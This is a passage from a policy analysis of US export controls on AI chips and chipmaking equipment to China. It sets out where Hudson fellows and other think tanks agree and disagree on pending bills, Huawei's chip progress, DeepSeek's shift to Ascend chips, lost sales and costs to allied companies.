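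In August 2026, Feith and Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at a University of California institute on conflict and cooperation, looked beyond chipmaking machines in a Wall Street Journal article, *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy*. The article discusses instruction set architectures, the languages used to give a processor instructions. Two of them, x86 and Arm, have dominated mainstream computing for over twenty years. Intel and AMD keep x86 almost entirely to themselves, while Arm licenses its architecture widely to other chip designers. Feith and Goodrich (2026) called this part of the industry a new choke point that policymakers had barely considered.

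The comparison with lithography has limits. An instruction set is a specification, so engineers can copy or replace it on paper, which they cannot do with an EUV machine. Instruction sets also matter most for the general-purpose processors in phones, computers and servers, and less for the specialized AI chips central to Feith's argument about compute.

### The bills in Congress

Three of the bills that Feith recommended are now close to becoming law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Political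 Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and McGuire expects all three measures to pass by the end of December.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, which could include the H200. Negotiators have also added language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips overseas. The Remote Access Security Act, Feith's choice for addressing that problem, is not among the three bills.

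Feith had made his case to Scott's committee in June, but that is weak evidence that he influenced Scott. The bills already had supporters in both parties, as Feith himself said, and Scott did not endorse them until almost six months later. Nvidia's position had changed in the meantime. In 2025, with White House support, the company had successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who champions the AI Overwatch Act, confronted Huang over Nvidia's past lobbying against his legislation and its current support for it.

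The committee has also begun the oversight of Commerce that Feith wanted. It has authorized a subpoena for Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

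## Where other think tanks agree and disagree with Hudson

Many in Washington agree with Feith and Sobolik. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is probably the closest to them. He told a House subcommittee in November 2025, in testimony titled *Protecting the Foundation*, that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are among the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China. But Feith took his figures on chip quality from McGuire, so their matching views on Huawei are not independent assessments.

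The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish national security think tank, also sees chips as China's weak point. In January, FDD (2026) published congressional testimony that called China's chip shortage "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. A few months earlier, FDD (2025) had claimed more modestly that good controls "delay and degrade" Chinese AI. At an April briefing held by FDD's advocacy arm, FDD Action (2026), Craig Singleton of FDD and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warned against trading the controls away in talks with Beijing. Sobolik had objected to the H20 deal on similar grounds. Also at AEI, Scissors and Wong (2026) accused Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China exploits, in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*.

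The most persistent critic is the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which judges technology policy largely by its effect on American industry. ITIF's Daniel Castro accepts that the Chinese military should not get advanced AI chips and wants targeted enforcement. But Castro (2026) argued in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that the AI Overwatch Act would expose even lawful sales to political uncertainty, and that a broad law on remote access would burden American cloud companies.

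Other institutions are divided. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) recommends selling China capable chips, but not the best ones. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said the controls "are not a panacea, but they have bought us some time", according to Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*.

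The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) takes no policy positions, and two of its advisers disagree, mainly about how much it is worth to delay China. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026), Wessner argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, so he would pair targeted limits with sustained investment at home. In his December 2025 Senate testimony, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen called the denial of chips and chipmaking equipment the most strategically significant American move in the AI race so far. Allen has often criticized how officials carried out that policy, and Wessner agrees that China should not get the most advanced technology.

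Alasdair Phillips-Robins, then at the Carnegie Endowment, took a middle view of the H200 decision. Feith had objected to the chip's power, but Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don’t Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, thought that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which model was sold. He cited an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year if it could, which would cut the American lead in installed AI compute from over tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. A couple of hundred thousand would leave most of the lead in place. He expected a big announcement followed by a trickle of chips. So far he has been right about deliveries to the mainland, although Beijing has done more than Washington to slow them.

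### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, concedes that the controls have caused China some friction, but argues that they have also sped up its push to do without American technology. According to ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, this happens because Chinese chipmakers lose their strongest competitor when Nvidia can't sell in China, and customers who would have preferred American chips buy local ones. The Brookings commentary adds that a larger market gives Huawei reason to invest more.

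Wessner and two colleagues supported this argument with a history in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from April 2025. Huawei seemed to be in irreversible decline after the first Trump administration cut it off from American technology in 2019. But by 2024 it was selling a phone, the Pura 70, with 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere. China's share of the world memory-chip market rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years. The Chinese government had mostly subsidized manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, but it then began to spend heavily on research too.

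In his June 2026 testimony, Feith flatly rejected the idea that controls only drive successful self-sufficiency. He argued that China took the lead in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles and drones without facing comparable American controls. Its drive for self-reliance predates the chip rules, he said, and it is still struggling in advanced AI chips, where the controls are strict. He said loosening them would "subsidize" Chinese self-sufficiency rather than prevent it.

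Feith's examples show that China can build a leading industry without export controls to provoke it, but they don't rule out that controls add to the push where they exist. Solar panels are also much easier to make than advanced chips, so the difference in results may have little to do with American policy. Allen, who also uses the solar and electric-vehicle examples, is more careful. He cites a 2024 Bernstein Research review, which found that China had done well in chip design and manufacturing but might miss its goals for equipment and materials. He thinks the complexity of each market segment predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls does.

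Allen also concedes, as Feith does not, that American controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, though he doesn't think this proves that they sped up China's progress toward it. American restrictions on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, alarmed China's leaders in 2018, and Beijing then told local governments to do everything in their power for the chip industry. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, a project that occupied more than 800 people full time at the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, so it was acting on fear of future ones.

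Allen sees no change in American policy that would persuade Beijing to give up. If he is right, the critics have a good explanation of what happened but a weak remedy. YMTC acted in response to a threat, and a new round of sales would not remove that threat, because a later president could stop them.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "self-sufficiency", which can mean making a larger share of one's own chips or making chips as good as anyone's. Huawei's history supports both sides. Allen points out that in 2019 Huawei released a 7-nanometer AI chip, made by TSMC in Taiwan, a year before Nvidia released one. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, has been stuck at about 7 nanometers for years. Huawei now depends less on foreign suppliers than it did in 2019, but it is also further behind Nvidia.

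### Huawei and DeepSeek in late 2026

Epoch AI, the research group behind Feith's smuggling estimate, has since measured how far behind China is in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The researchers used satellite images to count and measure the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

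Almost all of Horinger's computing comes from the Ascend 910C, which is not a purely Chinese product. Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Wessner and his colleagues put the number at 2 million, while McGuire's Council on Foreign Relations analysis says nearly 3 million. Each 910C needs two dies and each older 910B needs one. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 of the first and 600,000 of the second, by Epoch AI's estimate, so it had used:

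(907,000 × 2) + 600,000 = about 2.4 million dies

The Taiwanese dies could therefore account for most of these chips, or all of them by McGuire's figure. SMIC also makes dies for Huawei, so the true share is unknown. But the chips at Horinger are poor evidence that China has learned to make its own because of the controls.

The Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, is a better test because TSMC stopped supplying the shell companies when it discovered the fraud. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye 2026) puts the chip's performance at half that of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI rates the older 910C at about three quarters of an H100, so by this measure Huawei's newer chip is weaker. A year earlier, McGuire had noticed the same decline in Huawei's published plans and suspected that SMIC was having trouble.

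Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Feith's figure was 1 to 2 percent, but he compared Huawei with all American production, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

China is gaining most in memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it also expects the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period, which would offset much of China's gain.

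The critics' best recent evidence concerns software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and ITIF warned that developers who switch to Huawei's equivalent may not want to switch back. DeepSeek is now doing much of the work needed to switch. On September 30 it released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe an exchange in which DeepSeek gets computing power it can't buy elsewhere and Huawei gets a leading developer to make its chips useful. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

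On December 1, DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to the public on Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported DeepSeek's performance figures in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the median user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and the answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

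These are good speeds, but the wait is short largely because DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of the input on average, which left under 3,000 new tokens per request. The figures also cover running a finished model, not training one, and Chinese officials were still letting companies buy H200s for training in July. Even so, Feith's "no" does not account for the fact that a leading Chinese developer now serves many users on Huawei's chips, partly because it couldn't get enough of Nvidia's.

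### Lost sales and stronger rivals

ITIF's other main argument is that profits from China help American companies pay for research. Designing a new chip costs billions of dollars, but each additional copy costs little, so sales in China bring in large profits. In 2023, ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* warned of a "death spiral" in which lower sales would lead to less research, worse chips and still lower sales. It noted that China bought about a third of the world's semiconductors. The controls, however, cover only a small part of that trade.

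Some research supports the first link in this chain. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* cites a 2024 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who found that American companies lost revenue, profit and market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls, because the companies couldn't easily find other buyers.

The link from revenue to research looks weaker. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher examined 30 large semiconductor companies, using their calls with investors to identify which ones the October 2022 rules had affected. He compared research spending in the two years before and after the rules, and found that it rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and by 27 percent at the others. Schumacher doesn't credit the controls for the larger increase. The affected companies make products for AI data centers, and the AI boom was probably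 lifting their budgets. His comparison can't show what they would have spent if they had also kept their Chinese sales, but it is hard to reconcile with a death spiral.

Nvidia is an unusual case for the same reason. It earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire, and by August 2025 it was worth more than $4 trillion. McGuire also observed that it could barely keep up with American demand. A company that can sell every chip it makes loses little by refusing one customer, which is the opposite of the situation Crosignani and colleagues found. Nvidia's clearest loss, the H20 write-off, followed a sudden change in the rules, and a stable limit would have cost it less.

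Feith answers the revenue argument by saying that market share in China is the wrong measure. He wants American companies to lead the world in cloud services, models and data centers as well as chips, and he thinks that selling chips to China would help Chinese companies compete in all of these abroad. So far, the chip shortage does seem to have kept Chinese companies from expanding abroad. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data center outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei couldn't meet demand for its AI chips in China, so this autumn it put aside its plans to sell them worldwide. The Brookings commentary raises the concern that Huawei will eventually use its many phones and network devices abroad to build a market for its AI chips.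 That could happen if the chips were nearly as good as Nvidia's and Huawei had enough of them to export, but at present neither is true.

Both sides cite Beijing's treatment of Nvidia. ITIF noted that Chinese authorities told companies to stop buying Nvidia's products in September 2025, weeks after Washington had allowed H20 sales again. Castro adds that they reportedly told state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips that November and discouraged purchases of the H200 in January 2026. ITIF takes this as proof that the American ban had been giving China what it wanted. McGuire considered the refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, but Beijing's later resistance to the more advanced H200 weakens that explanation.

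Beijing's restrictions weaken the fellows' warnings, since H200s that never leave Hong Kong can't strengthen Chinese AI. But ITIF's reading also creates a problem for its own policy, because sales can take customers from Huawei only if Beijing lets those customers buy, and Beijing has repeatedly limited their purchases to protect Huawei. ITIF would answer that Washington should bargain for market access, which Chinese companies would welcome. However, ITIF's claim that China already has a surplus of computing power is hard to reconcile with the sharp rise in H200 server prices there.

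Allen argues that if the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, Beijing would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, and nobody would defend the sale on the grounds that the revenue paid for research. He admits the example is extreme. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, gave Congress nearly the same example, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. It is a fair answer to anyone who thinks sales always help the seller. But submarines have no civilian market, while most AI chips do commercial work, so the comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much military value the chips have.

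### Pressure on allies and the cost to their companies

Other think tanks disagree less with Hudson about chipmaking equipment. Even in 2023, ITIF made an exception for "truly choke-point" machines, and Wessner and his colleagues thought controls could work on equipment because it is heavy, rare and hard to install without help. Phillips-Robins went as far as Feith in endorsing a ban on all immersion DUV machines for China, though he advised calm about the H200.

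Ball (2025), testifying for the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, told Congress that China makes every Huawei AI chip and all of its high-bandwidth memory with immersion DUV machines from one Dutch company, ASML. (His statement would not cover the dies that Huawei got from TSMC.) He added that Chinese plants that make older chips stockpile the machines they can still buy, or move them to advanced production lines.

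ITIF objected in 2023 that controls would shift sales and customer feedback from allied companies to Chinese toolmakers. Where only the United States restricted a product, as with some chip-testing equipment, Japanese suppliers could take the orders. Feith draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap, that Washington should make the allies match its rules.

Allen doubts that the allies would lose much. He quotes Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, who told analysts in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from global demand for silicon wafers and has no "specific China element" in its models. If China can't buy a machine, a plant elsewhere will need it to make the same chips. Allen concludes that the controls changed who bought which machines but probably did not change total demand.

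This argument is more convincing for the controls that existed in 2024 than for the MATCH Act, which would also stop sales of immersion machines to plants that make older chips. Allen himself writes that companies outside China are wary of building such plants because they fear Chinese overcapacity. Some of the demand for these machines might therefore disappear, at least for a few years, instead of moving outside China. That would help explain ASML's possible loss of up to $9 billion in sales and the Dutch government's resistance.

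Applying American rules to Dutch and Japanese machines could also hurt American suppliers. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that American companies affected by export controls were not forming new relationships with firms in allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. One possible reason is that foreign buyers prefer suppliers whom Washington is less likely to restrict. If so, the rules would give Dutch and Japanese manufacturers a reason to design their machines without American parts.

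ITIF also correctly predicted retaliation. China had already barred some purchases from the American memory maker Micron and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, another metal used in chips. If Feith is right about why the administration shelved the Affiliates Rule, such threats can sway Washington too.

Phillips-Robins says Washington has created another difficulty for itself. American officials have for years asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales for the sake of collective security, but since December 2025 they have done so while the United States approves sales of H200s to China.
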